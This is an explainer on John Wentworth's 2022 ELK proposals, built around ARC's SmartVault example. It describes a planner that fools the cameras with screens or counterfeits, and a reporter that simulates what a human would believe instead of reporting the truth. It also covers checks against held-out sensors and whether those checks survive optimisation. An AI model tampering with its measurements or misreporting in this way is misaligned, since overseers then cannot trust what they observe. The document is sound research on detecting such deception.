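# John Wentworth's "Some Hacky ELK Ideas" (2022): detecting sensor tampering with held-out data and natural abstractions

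## The vault problem, the ELK contest and the natural abstraction hypothesis before February 2022

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting a trained model to report facts that it represents internally but does not show in its ordinary output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on making AI systems do what people intend, posed the problem in December 2021 and offered prizes for solutions in January 2022. John Wentworth, a researcher, published the short post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* in February, the month the contest closed. ARC wanted a model that answers questions honestly in plain language. Wentworth asked only whether one can tell when a predictive model is internally predicting that something will deceive its sensors. The post relies on ARC's account of the problem, which has an unusually strict standard for failure, and on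 Wentworth's own theory of why different minds should arrive at the same concepts.

### A diamond, a camera and a screen

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through most of the problem on one toy case. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop even a sophisticated thief if somebody combines them in the right way. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to run the actuators, so an AI system runs them. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show from the video so far and a plan (a sequence of actuator moves). A search process, the planner, tries many plans and picks the one whose predicted video scores best under a model of how humans would rate it.

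Most of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the humans judge them only by the video. If the videos look alike, a plan that loses the diamond but puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera scores the same as a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal. Using the screen is an example of sensor tampering, which is an action that makes sensor readings stop reflecting the part of the world we care about.

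The predictor, however, got the video right. It could predict that the camera would go on showing a diamond after a thief had taken it only if its internal computation somehow represented the screen. This is the "latent knowledge" in the problem's name. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knows". Roughly, they counted the predictor as knowing a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracked that fact and its predictions were accurate because of that feature. They considered extra cameras a sensible precaution but would not rely on them for a solution.

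The goal of ELK is to train a reporter, a second output on the same network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The obvious way to train one is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is crude and people can be sure what happened. Training rewards the reporter for matching people's answers on these cases, in the hope that it will stay honest on the hard ones.

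To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Two different reporters then fit the easy cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and looks up which human category covers it. The human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred and uses the video and the plan to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

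Two cases in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) show the difference. The question in both rows is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a human would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes (right) |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

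Only the top row can supply trustworthy training data, and the two reporters give the same answers there. Adding cases of clumsy tampering doesn't separate them, because a person can see a clumsy screen and both reporters then answer "no". Their training error is identical, so the data don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its error, toward either one. If a case like the bottom row enters the training set with its wrong label, the human simulator has lower error because it reproduces the mistake. If training produces the human simulator, the planner can again succeed by fooling people.

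### Builder, breaker and the contest

ARC approaches this problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to defeat it. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside, and a bad reporter that the strategy might produce there. The builder can object that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter instead. The strategy is rejected if the objection fails, however unlikely the scenario. Christiano and colleagues conceded that no real network will be a tidy Bayes net, but they still require a strategy to succeed in that case because a predictor could work that way.

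The breaker must still show that the wrong answer concerns something concrete, that it is indisputably wrong, and that the model understands the question and knows the answer is wrong. A dispute over whether some odd arrangement of atoms counts as a diamond does not qualify.

In one round, one person operates the vault and supplies the labels while trying to fool a second person who is watching. If the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a human could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer considers only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the answer wrong, so the direct translator scores better. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes every test that a human operator can set, but fails when the planner exploits a physical effect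 that no human knows about.

The builder can also penalise complex reporters. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator is closer to a dictionary, so a preference for simple reporters ought to favour the translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. If the predictor models the room atom by atom, the dictionary entry for "diamond" becomes long, with no limit on its length. The model of the human stays the same size, so past some point the human simulator is simpler than the translator.

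Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard because they feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it. They also found that they could reject ideas on paper much faster than by running experiments. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. Under this standard, a far-fetched failure counts as much as a likely one, so the fact that ARC has "broken" a proposal reveals rather little about how it would do on an actual system. This matters for Wentworth's proposals, which were never meant to survive every counterexample.

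In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), a strategy earned $5,000, even if it didn't solve ELK, when it survived every counterexample already on ARC's list, so that the breaker would need a new one. A proposal could earn $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Holden Karnofsky, an ARC board member, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

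The list was demanding because a proposal had to cope with all of its features at once, or else argue that some of them were impossible. Among them:

- The predictor's concepts can differ from human concepts as severely as the breaker likes, and translating between them can take any amount of computation.
- Simulating the human is cheap by comparison, and a model can sometimes work out what the human will believe before it has worked out what is true.
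- The predictor's model of the world can be enormous and still have a short description, as a few physical laws can generate a huge simulation.
- Some tampering looks innocent throughout, resembles no detectable tampering in any way a human could recognise, and leaves no later experiment that would expose it.

ARC also warned entrants to expect the reply that you "get what you train for". For any strategy, the breaker will imagine a model that pursues exactly the quantity the strategy rewards.

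Builders had little freedom to change the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues took an existing model as a benchmark and asked for a version that also answers questions, with similar training requirements, speed and accuracy. A builder could add a reporter and a little extra training, but could not force the predictor to reason in human terms if that made its predictions worse, because somebody else would then build the better predictor without the safeguard. ARC suspected that better data would never be enough under these conditions, and that a winning entry would have to use the model's internals. Entries were due by 15 February.

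### Wentworth's bet on shared concepts

Every counterexample on ARC's list starts from a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours. Christiano and colleagues worried most about cases where a network's internal categories match nothing a human would recognise as a concept. They granted that large models might instead use mostly human concepts that researchers had not yet located.

Wentworth already favored something close to the second possibility. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), starts with the physical claim that, for most systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds to little more than how fast the gear turns. The hypothesis also holds that these summaries are the concepts humans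 use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. The physical claim could be true even if the claim about minds is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Wentworth gave the idea a mathematical form, and in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (2022) applied it to the vault. Treat the predictor as a probability distribution over what the camera will show, given a plan. Let the variables X₁, …, Xₙ be the frames of the video. A natural abstraction is then part of a summary F(X), a function of all the frames that holds less information than the frames do and that makes most of them approximately independent:

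P[X₁, …, Xₙ | F(X)] ≈ P[X₁ | F(X)] × … × P[Xₙ | F(X)]

Once you know F(X), one more frame gives you almost no information about most of the others. F(X) must also be smaller than the video, because the complete video would trivially pass the independence test. F(X) should include the diamond's appearance, which helps to predict hundreds of frames, but not a speck that appears only in frames 192 and 193.

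How would one find F(X)? The procedure in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) is resampling, and it rests on the thought that a good concept is one you could learn from many different places:

1. Draw a value for every variable from the joint distribution.
2. Pick one variable at random and throw its value away.
3. Draw a new value for it from the same distribution, given the current values of all the others.
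4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a long time, and see what information about the starting values is still there.

An example with ten frames shows why this works. Each frame carries one bit for the diamond's colour, which is the same in every frame, and one bit of noise that is independent of every other frame. If all the bits are fair coin flips, the whole video holds eleven bits of information, one for the colour and ten for the noise.

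If we discard frame 4 and redraw it, the new frame is certain to get the old colour, because the other nine frames all agree on it. Those frames carry no information about frame 4's noise bit, so the new noise bit is random and the original is lost. After ten redraws, an average of about 3.5 of the ten original noise bits remain untouched. It takes about 29 redraws on average to reach every frame at least once, and by then all ten are lost. The colour bit survives however long the process runs, because at every step nine other frames store a copy of it. F(X) is therefore the colour, which is one bit out of eleven, and the ten frames are independent given that bit.

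The colour lasts indefinitely in this example because every frame copies it perfectly. Wentworth's own two-variable example is a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, the result is preserved forever, but if it is wrong one time in ten, a hundred steps erase practically all information about the result. Strictly, only information that every redraw conserves perfectly will last. In practice, what matters is the rate of loss, which redundancy greatly reduces. If each of the ten frames showed the wrong colour one time in ten, the majority colour would flip only about once in two thousand redraws. F(X) can therefore be read more loosely as the information that resampling takes very long to destroy.

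Wentworth used this to derive a stronger result for systems in which each part interacts directly only with its neighbours. In these systems, parts that are far enough apart are independent given the information that resampling conserves. In the gear, once you know the overall rotation, knowing how atoms rattle on one side doesn't help you predict how they rattle on the other. Wentworth was aiming for what he called "physics-level rigor", and expected the proofs to contain subtle errors that a mathematician could patch.

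F(X) is attractive for ELK because it comes from the predictor's own distribution and needs no human labels. ARC's problem arises because the training data record what people believe, which gives the human simulator something to imitate. If the hypothesis is right, F(X) should pick out things people already have words for, and should distinguish a diamond on a screen from the diamond in the vault. A breaker can still stipulate a predictor whose abstractions are alien, and a hypothesis about what most minds learn does not rule that out. But the contest let a builder argue that a listed feature was impossible, and a proved version of the hypothesis, which Wentworth did not have, might have supplied such an argument.

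The calculation was also still too slow to run on large models, and it would have returned information about the diamond, the wall and the lighting mixed together in a single summary, with no known way to separate them. Wentworth's idea was to separate them by redrawing some variables more often than others. For example, redrawing the pixels that show the diamond more often should remove information about the diamond faster than information about the wall. He had not yet worked out the mathematics but hoped to do so within a few months. The "hacky ideas" of February 2022 were rough approximations to this unfinished calculation.

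## February 2022: checking a plan against sensors the planner ignores

A simple precaution against a doctored camera is a second camera that the AI system isn't using. Several readers of the Alignment Research Center's report suggested something like this, and Christiano replied on 31 December 2021 in the center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. In the first version he considered, the owner installs extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and never asks the model to predict their readings. The people who label episodes for the reporter do see those readings, so they will sometimes notice a trick that doesn't show on the main camera.

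Christiano worried that training would just produce a better human simulator, which predicts every sensor's readings and then answers as a person who had seen them all would. That need not take much more computation than simulating someone who sees one camera. The model might notice the new sensors, or learn enough about the owner's past behaviour to guess where they are. Its guesses don't have to be right, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would record and include that in what the simulated person sees. The labels improve, but the reporter still gives a person's beliefs, so it misses any trick that none of the sensors detect.

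### One question and no reporter

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* keeps the extra sensors but makes two changes. First, it trains no reporter. Wentworth thought an honest reporter was as hard to get as an honest question-answerer in general, and that access to the predictor's internal computation made no important difference. Second, it leaves the extra sensors out of the planner's score. The predictor still trains on these held-out readings and forecasts them along with everything else. To check a plan, one compares the predictor's forecasts for the scored and held-out sensors. If it forecasts that the scored camera will show a diamond and the held-out camera an empty pedestal, it is forecasting tampering.

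Christiano's objection does not apply here. It relied on the AI being able to predict sensors that people thought they had hidden, and Wentworth's scheme needs the predictor to do exactly that. The scheme also has no reporter that could turn into a human simulator.

Wentworth's check doesn't provide the plain-language answers that made up most of what ARC asked for. He considered that part "harder than everything else about the problem combined" and doubted that it was central. ARC's report partly supports his view. Christiano and colleagues wrote that evaluators who could ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room would know enough to avoid plans that involve tampering. But they wanted to use the answer while choosing a plan, so that even a full-strength search would gain nothing from tampering, whereas Wentworth's check comes after the planner has chosen. They also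 thought it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it.

Asking about the sensors can even work better than asking about the diamond. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Wentworth, Alex Flint and Rob Miles, describes a plan that permanently feeds every sensor the readings it would have had if the system had done nothing. The real diamond then no longer affects any reading, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and reuse the same internal variable for the fake diamond in the false readings. Even a perfect direct translator would then answer that the diamond is in the vault. But the predictor must still represent the switch to false readings, so the translator should correctly answer whether the sensors have been tampered with.

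This question may also fail in the write-up's next case, where a plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can infer only that the readings will look normal whatever the second AI does, and it may never compute whether tampering occurs. A held-out sensor helps with the first case if the false feed doesn't cover it, because the predictor then has to model the real diamond to forecast that sensor correctly. It doesn't help if the feed covers every sensor.

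### Why the planner has no reason to fool a held-out sensor

Wentworth's model has four ingredients:

- *Early*: the readings of the scored sensors before the plan begins.
- *A*: the actions that make up the plan.
- *Late*: the readings of the scored sensors after the plan begins.
- *Hold*: the held-out readings, which the predictor sees in training and the planner does not use.

The predictor supplies a joint probability distribution over all the readings for each plan:

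P[Early, Late, Hold | do(A)]

The notation do(A) means that we set the plan from outside, as an intervention, instead of merely observing that it happened. Wentworth assumed that actions cannot affect earlier readings and that the predictor's distribution reflects this:

P[Early | do(A)] = P[Early]

Every plan therefore starts from the same footage. The planner picks the plan A* with the highest expected score, where u is a function that says how good the later scored readings look:

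A* = the A that maximises E[u(Late) | do(A), Early]

*Hold* does not appear in this expression. The expectation adds up the probabilities of all possible held-out readings for each value of *Late*, so differences between those readings don't affect it. Two plans that give the same distribution over *Late* therefore get the same score, even if only one fools the held-out sensors. If fooling them also uses resources that could have made the scored readings more reliable, that plan scores lower and the planner chooses the other. Wentworth thought this was probably enough to catch tampering by the planner, but not by an outside thief with their own reasons to fool the owner.

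Everitt, Carey and colleagues had already worked out a general version of this argument in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They draw a decision problem as a graph whose arrows show causal effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can change its utility through that variable. Such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. In Wentworth's model, an arrow runs from the plan to *Hold*, since a plan can affect the held-out sensors, but none runs from *Hold* to the score.

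It is easy to add that missing arrow back by mistake. Suppose a guard watches the held-out camera live and runs into the vault when something looks wrong. The scored camera will film the guard, so the held-out reading now affects the score, and a plan that keeps the guard from reacting scores better. Wentworth's check avoids this particular problem because it compares forecasts, which people can do before anyone carries out the plan.

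### An invented example with four plans

The following numbers are invented. The vault has one scored camera and one held-out camera, and a plan's score is the probability that the scored camera keeps showing a diamond.

| Plan | Score | Held-out camera shows | Check | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.95 | Diamond | Passes | Safe |
| Put a screen in front of the scored camera | 0.99 | Empty pedestal | Fails | Stolen |
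| Put a separate screen in front of each camera | 0.985 | Diamond | Passes | Stolen |
| Put one distant screen in view of both cameras | 0.992 | Diamond | Passes | Stolen |

Guarding scores lowest because the thief sometimes wins. Adding a second screen lowers the score slightly because it uses actuator time that could have gone into placing the first screen more carefully.

If only the first three plans are available, the planner chooses the single screen, which scores 0.99. The predictor forecasts a diamond on one camera and an empty pedestal on the other, so the check catches the tampering, as Wentworth expected. Screening both cameras would have escaped the check, but the planner gains nothing from the second screen, which lowers its score by 0.005.

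Suppose the distant screen is also an option, and that it is slightly more reliable because it is larger and steadier than one mounted close to a lens. The planner chooses it for the extra 0.002. The screen happens to cover the held-out camera as well, so both forecasts show a diamond and the check passes even though the diamond is gone. The planner wasn't trying to fool the held-out camera, but its calculation ignored that camera, so it had no reason to avoid fooling it.

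### Fooling the held-out sensor by accident

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that comparing a scored sensor with a held-out one requires knowing how their readings relate when nobody has interfered. This is easy for two identical cameras on the ceiling, the commenter wrote, because their pictures should agree up to a shift of perhaps one pixel. But a screen far from both cameras changes both pictures in the same way, so they still agree.

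A second commenter added that the problem gets worse as the number of scored sensors grows. A planner scored on a single camera has reason to fool only that one, but if it is scored on a grid of cameras and only a few are held out, its easiest option may be a trick that works on every camera at once, such as a counterfeit diamond.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each small screen works with probability 0.998, independently of the others, and that a counterfeit diamond fools every camera together with probability 0.98. Screening ten scored cameras separately succeeds with probability 0.9802, slightly higher than the counterfeit. With eleven cameras, the probability drops to 0.978, and the counterfeit becomes the more likely to succeed. By installing the eleventh camera, the owner makes crude tampering harder but also pushes the planner to replace the screens, which the held-out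 cameras would expose, with a counterfeit they can't detect.

The same difficulty had come up in earlier work on incentives. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, considered an AI system that picks opponents for new players of a mobile game and tries to maximise what they spend. If it matches a beginner with a strong opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword, the beginner concludes that the sword won the fight. One proposed remedy removes the incentive to change the player's opinion of the items by scoring the system on what the player would have bought if that opinion had not changed. But if the opinion is correlated with something that still affects the score, such as the player's knowledge of the game, the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the opinion on purpose. The researchers who proposed the remedy agreed that a variable can change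 as a side effect, and they adopted the word "instrumental" partly to distinguish side effects from changes the system has an incentive to cause.

The missing condition is what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Removing an incentive to control something makes a system safe only if that thing is "stable", meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Their example is a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places, but you can fumble with it or even use it as a mallet without opening it.

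They also simulated a content recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Removing the incentive to shape users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it, and random recommendations also caused some drift. A held-out camera that shares a line of sight with a scored one is unstable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues considered stability hard to prove, although a single bad case is enough to disprove it.

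The comment thread on Wentworth's post suggested making held-out sensors more stable by holding out entire kinds of data. The check should work best when faking the held-out kind takes work unrelated to faking the scored kinds. For example, the held-out sensor could be a scale under the pedestal, since a screen that fools a camera wouldn't change the weight. But a picture and a weight are related less obviously than two pictures from the same ceiling, so someone has to use episodes they trust to establish what agreement looks like.

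A counterfeit of the right weight would still pass. In the worst case that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagined, tiny machines take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes that reproduce the result of almost any experiment. If you broke an egg, the machines would supply the cracking sound and then the yolk. Wentworth's planner would not be rewarded for doing this just to fool the held-out sensors. But the proposal still fails by ARC's standard, because a breaker only has to describe a world where this plan also gives the best readings on the scored sensors. It could still be useful on systems where the easiest tampering is crude. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) later addressed the harder case directly, with datasets in which all the measurements can be wrong together.

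### How often the check can be used

Another commenter asked what to do when the check fails, and said the only safe response seemed to be to shut the project down. Anyone who uses the result to improve the design is now optimising the whole setup to avoid a mismatch between the sensors, and a setup optimised that way may pass the check without being honest. The commenter called the proposal a one-time-use recipe for finding out that you have failed to solve ELK, and Wentworth agreed completely.

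With the first three plans for the invented vault, this goes wrong after one rejection. The check rejects the single screen, so the owner asks for the next best plan, the pair of screens at 0.985, which passes. The owner never gets to the third plan, guarding the diamond. Subtracting a large penalty from every plan that fails the check has the same result, because the held-out camera then becomes part of the score.

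A reply in the thread argued that "one-time" is too strong if people respond to a failure by trying a completely different approach. It distinguished three types of system:

- Type A fails the held-out check.
- Type B passes the check but still deceives people in the real world.
- Type C passes and is honest.

The check distinguishes A from the other two types, but not B from C. Each new design that turns out to be type A is evidence that designs of this sort tend to fool sensors, which makes B a likelier explanation when a design finally passes. The ratio of B to C should rise gradually, however, so a pass remains evidence of honesty for several rounds, especially if the held-out sensors are different in kind and hard to fool.

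As an example with invented numbers, suppose sensor-fooling is equally likely to be common or rare. If it is common, 70 percent of designs are type A, 20 percent type B and 10 percent type C. If it is rare, the shares are 10, 5 and 85 percent. A design that passes on the first attempt has a 79 percent probability of being honest. That probability falls to 52 percent if one design failed before it and 37 percent if two did, and it levels off at about a third as failures accumulate. The check is still useful after two failures, because an unchecked design would then have only about a 12 percent probability of being honest.

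These figures assume that each new design is a fresh draw, made without trying to get around the check. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, later showed how much this assumption matters. In his example, one training idea in ten produces an aligned AI, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned systems and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If developers discard each system that fails and try another idea, the first to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If they train the system to pass, and passing is easy to learn without becoming aligned, the chance probably stays near the original 10 percent. A commenter objected that real attempts are correlated, since alignment may be easy enough for many ideas to work or so hard that almost none do. The two possibilities in the vault calculation introduce this kind of correlation, which is why the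 figure falls with each failure.

The critic in the 2022 thread accepted the reasoning about types A, B and C and admitted to having almost written "once or twice", but still worried about how people would behave. A team that expects several attempts may fool itself by making too many, and end up with a design that gets past the check without anyone noticing. The critic wanted teams to begin with a strong argument that the system is safe and to treat the held-out sensors as a last line of defence that should never trigger. If it does trigger, they should start over with a better argument and, ideally, new and different sensors to hold out.

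## February 2022: detecting an outside thief by small details of the diamond

The planner ignores held-out sensors because they don't affect its score. But an alarm from any sensor could get an outside thief caught, so the thief has reason to tamper with the held-out cameras as well as the scored ones. If the predictor forecasts that this tampering will succeed, it also forecasts a diamond on every camera, and comparing the forecasts reveals no discrepancy.

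*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* distinguishes thieves by what they know. Once the screens are up, a thief can control what every camera sees, but the earlier footage already exists. Wentworth used that footage as the held-out data. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief never noticed, the picture on the screen will lack it, and comparing the picture with the earlier footage should reveal the difference.

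### Two diamonds in one video

The reasoning comes from Wentworth's companion post on natural abstractions. The real diamond looks the same in many frames, so a flaw visible in one should be visible in the others. An imperfect fake breaks this pattern when the screen goes up. The early frames still predict one another, and so do the late ones, because the fake is consistent with itself. But a flaw in the early frames carries no information about the late frames. The apparent single diamond is therefore two separate abstractions, and F(X), the summary of everything the frames share, contains both.

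This suggests a test:

1. Fix the plan.
2. Have the predictor generate many pairs of early and late footage under that plan.
3. Measure how much the early diamond's appearance tells you about the late diamond's appearance.
4. Compare the result with what you would expect if the diamond stayed where it was.

Write E for the flaws visible early and L for those visible late. The quantity in step 3 is their mutual information:

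I(E; L | do(A)) = H(E | do(A)) + H(L | do(A)) − H(E, L | do(A))

Here H is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the predictor is about something before seeing it.

As an invented example, suppose there are ten possible flaws, and the predictor assigns each an independent 50% chance of being present. There are several frames from before the screen goes up and several from after. A thief who doesn't know whether the diamond has a particular flaw flips a coin to decide whether to put that flaw on the fake.

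| What the predictor expects | Bits in F(X) | Bits shared by early and late frames | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real diamond stays | 10 | 10 | Passes |
| A fake by a thief who knows seven flaws | 13 | 7 | Fails |
| A fake by a thief who knows none | 20 | 0 | Fails |
| A live picture of the real diamond, relayed to the screen | 10 | 10 | Passes |

For the thief who knows seven flaws, F(X) contains thirteen bits: those seven, the three remaining bits of the real diamond, and three different bits of the fake. The early and late footage each contain ten of these bits, so they share seven.

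Wentworth noted that one might spot a second diamond just by counting the possible values of F(X), but that other changes in the scene could easily affect the count. The thief could also defeat this test by leaving every unknown flaw off the fake. F(X) would then hold ten bits in all four rows, but the shared bits would still drop to seven or zero.

The predictor has to generate the early footage too, because E is fixed once someone has looked at the actual early frames, and a fixed quantity has zero mutual information with anything else. Checking whether the forecast repeats the flaws in the actual footage would miss a plan that contains a drawing of the diamond, made by a planner that had seen that footage, because the drawing matches on all ten flaws. If the predictor generates new early footage while the plan stays fixed, the diamond's flaws vary but the drawing's don't, so the two share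 zero bits. A plan to photograph the diamond and then display the photograph would still pass.

A middling score is ambiguous. Seven shared bits could mean that a thief who knows seven flaws is certain to succeed, or that a thief who knows none has about a 22 percent chance of succeeding. Scoring each flaw separately helps distinguish the two cases. In the first, seven flaws share a full bit each and the other three share nothing, while in the second, every flaw shares about half a bit.

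### What the flaw test assumes

This test depends much more on the natural abstraction hypothesis than the held-out sensor check does. To compare two cameras, you only need to know how their pictures relate when nobody has interfered. To conclude from the flaws that a theft is coming, you also need to assume that what the owner means by "the same diamond" is the information that persists from frame to frame. If the hypothesis were false, the mutual information would still be correct, but it might have little to do with theft. For example, if a cleaner polished away all ten flaws and left no trace of them, the early and late frames would share zero bits even though the diamond never left its pedestal.

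The measurement also has to exclude the wall behind the diamond. A textured wall might contribute thousands of shared bits, so losing ten would barely change the total. Wentworth had no general way to separate F(X) into individual concepts, though in a simple vault someone could mark the relevant pixels by hand. That manual step is one reason to call the idea "hacky".

A commenter proposed adding a detail, such as a watermark, a timestamp or a scratch, that a thief couldn't learn from the diamond alone. Where the mark goes determines which thief it can expose. A scratch on the lens still appears when a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, so it helps only against someone who replaces the camera's signal. A fresh scratch on the diamond helps against someone working from old photographs, but a thief who can examine the diamond will copy the scratch.

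The method needs some real readings, so checking more details doesn't help if the screen was there before the first frame. The early and late footage then show the same fake image, so all ten bits match and the footage passes the test. Wentworth called this "starting in the Matrix" and thought nothing could solve it even in principle, because the screens can imitate whatever the real room would have done.

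Christiano and colleagues also needed a trusted starting point in their example of an AI system asked to put a strawberry on a plate. They thought it might be unclear whether a given arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, so they proposed asking repeatedly where the object came from, until the answer reached a strawberry plant that existed before the AI had done anything strange.

### A thief who can run the reporter

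Wentworth set another limit with a diagonal argument, in which someone consults a prediction and then makes it false. Suppose the thief has a copy of the whole system, including a reporter that must say whether the thief will take the diamond. The thief follows a simple rule:

- If the reporter answers "yes", leave the diamond alone.
- If it answers "no", take the diamond.

Whichever answer the reporter gives is wrong. Better training can't fix this, because the rule works against any reporter whose answer the thief can see before acting. The rule also defeats Wentworth's own checks, since the thief can run the predictor and act only when a check passes.

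A reporter that may decline to commit itself seems to avoid this problem, and there is a formal precedent. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) studied an idealised oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle must correctly answer whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. They considered a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

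If the oracle always answers 1 ("yes"), the program always returns 0, and if the oracle always answers 0, the program always returns 1, so both answers are false. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes through the same cases and concludes that only the fifty-fifty answer is consistent.

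This removes the contradiction but tells the owner of the vault nothing. Fallenstein and colleagues made every call to the oracle an independent random event, so the owner and the thief can get different answers. The thief takes the diamond half the time, whatever the owner hears. If the thief can see the owner's answer, randomising doesn't help, because the thief can wait for that answer and then do the opposite. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) makes the loss of information precise in a different setting. Because reflective oracles may randomise, nobody can use them to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

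Saying "unsure" is more honest than flipping a coin, but the thief can add a third line to the rule: if the reporter answers "unsure", take the diamond. Anyone who knew both the rule and the answer would then know the diamond was about to be taken, even though the answer isn't false.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one reads ARC's guarantee. Christiano and colleagues asked that the model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some alternative. When the reporter answers "unsure", the thief will take the diamond, so "yes" looks like a better answer. But if the reporter had answered "yes", the thief would have left the diamond alone. "Unsure" therefore breaks the guarantee if we judge "yes" by what actually happens, but not if we judge it by what would happen if the reporter gave that answer. Wentworth acknowledged that the argument's force depends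 somewhat on which guarantee one wants.

The owner could reject every plan that gets "unsure". This protects against false reassurance, but a thief with access to the system could then block any plan by making the theft depend on the answer. A reporter also needs a limit on how often it may refuse to answer. *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that the problem becomes trivial if a system need not generalise beyond its training data, since it can memorise the data and refuse all other cases.

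Wentworth assumed that the thief has no access to the system. He thought this was reasonable for ELK, which he saw as a deliberately narrow problem, but not for AI alignment as a whole.

### A live picture of the real diamond

A third thief, intermediate between the one who misses a flaw and the one who can run the system, knows the diamond perfectly but has no access to the predictor, planner or reporter. This thief could carry the diamond off, film it, and send the live picture to screens in front of the cameras. Every flaw would still appear in the late footage because the picture comes from the real diamond. Wentworth had no solution for this case, though he expected one to exist in principle.

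The flaw test fails here because it can detect whether an appearance persists but not why. Christiano and colleagues gave a similar example in which someone replaces a chair at 7:05 with one chosen to look identical. They wrote that at 7:06 it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, when the real reason is that somebody picked a good match. They wanted a reporter to distinguish these explanations, even if it couldn't describe how the swap happened.

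Consider two plans for the vault, one that locks a side door and one that leaves it open. If the door is locked, the thief fails and the cameras show the diamond. If it is open, the thief takes the diamond and the cameras show the relayed picture. With a perfect relay, the predictor's distribution over readings is identical:

P[readings | do(lock)] = P[readings | do(open)]

No test based only on these distributions can approve one plan and reject the other. Wentworth hoped that the plans themselves still differ. Someone who understood doors and thieves well enough could tell from the plans alone which one loses the diamond. The difficulty is getting that understanding out of the predictor when its two forecasts are identical.

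A commenter objected to describing the readings as identical. The commenter wrote that the readings taken after the tampering may be identical, but something in the earlier readings led the predictor to predict tampering, and the only problem is that "the predictor knows what signs to look for, and humans do not". For instance, the early footage from outside the vault might show an unfamiliar van. If the predictor does connect the van with a theft, the task is to extract that inference, which is the original ELK problem.

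But training may not teach the predictor to make the connection. It rewards accurate forecasts of the readings, and a perfect relay makes the forecast the same with or without a theft. The sign could also be in the plan rather than in any reading, as with the unlocked door.

### When the predictor never works out where the diamond is

Wentworth himself raised the possibility that an efficient predictor computes only what it needs for its forecasts. Once a screen covers the camera, the predictor may no longer need the real diamond's location, and a reporter would then have no stored location to read.

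Such a case may not count as a failure under ARC's rules. Christiano and colleagues listed informal signs that a model knows a fact. One is that its predictions for the input score much better than they would have if the fact had been otherwise. With a perfect relay, the readings are the same either way, so this sign is absent. They didn't treat the signs as necessary conditions, so its absence doesn't prove that the predictor is ignorant. But a breaker would have trouble presenting the case as unambiguous.

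Wentworth suggested extracting the predictor's model of the world and calculating "what latent predictions that world-model would make". In his companion post, he pointed out that the way things move can be a natural abstraction. You can estimate the diamond's position and orientation in one frame from those in the previous two. If it rolls from the 10-centimetre mark to the 12-centimetre mark in one frame, you would expect it near 14 in the next. You could learn this rule from many different sets of three frames, so it is redundant information of the kind that resampling preserves. The predictor could keep the rule even when it no longer applies it to the diamond behind the screen. Someone who recovered the rule could apply it repeatedly, starting from the last real frames.

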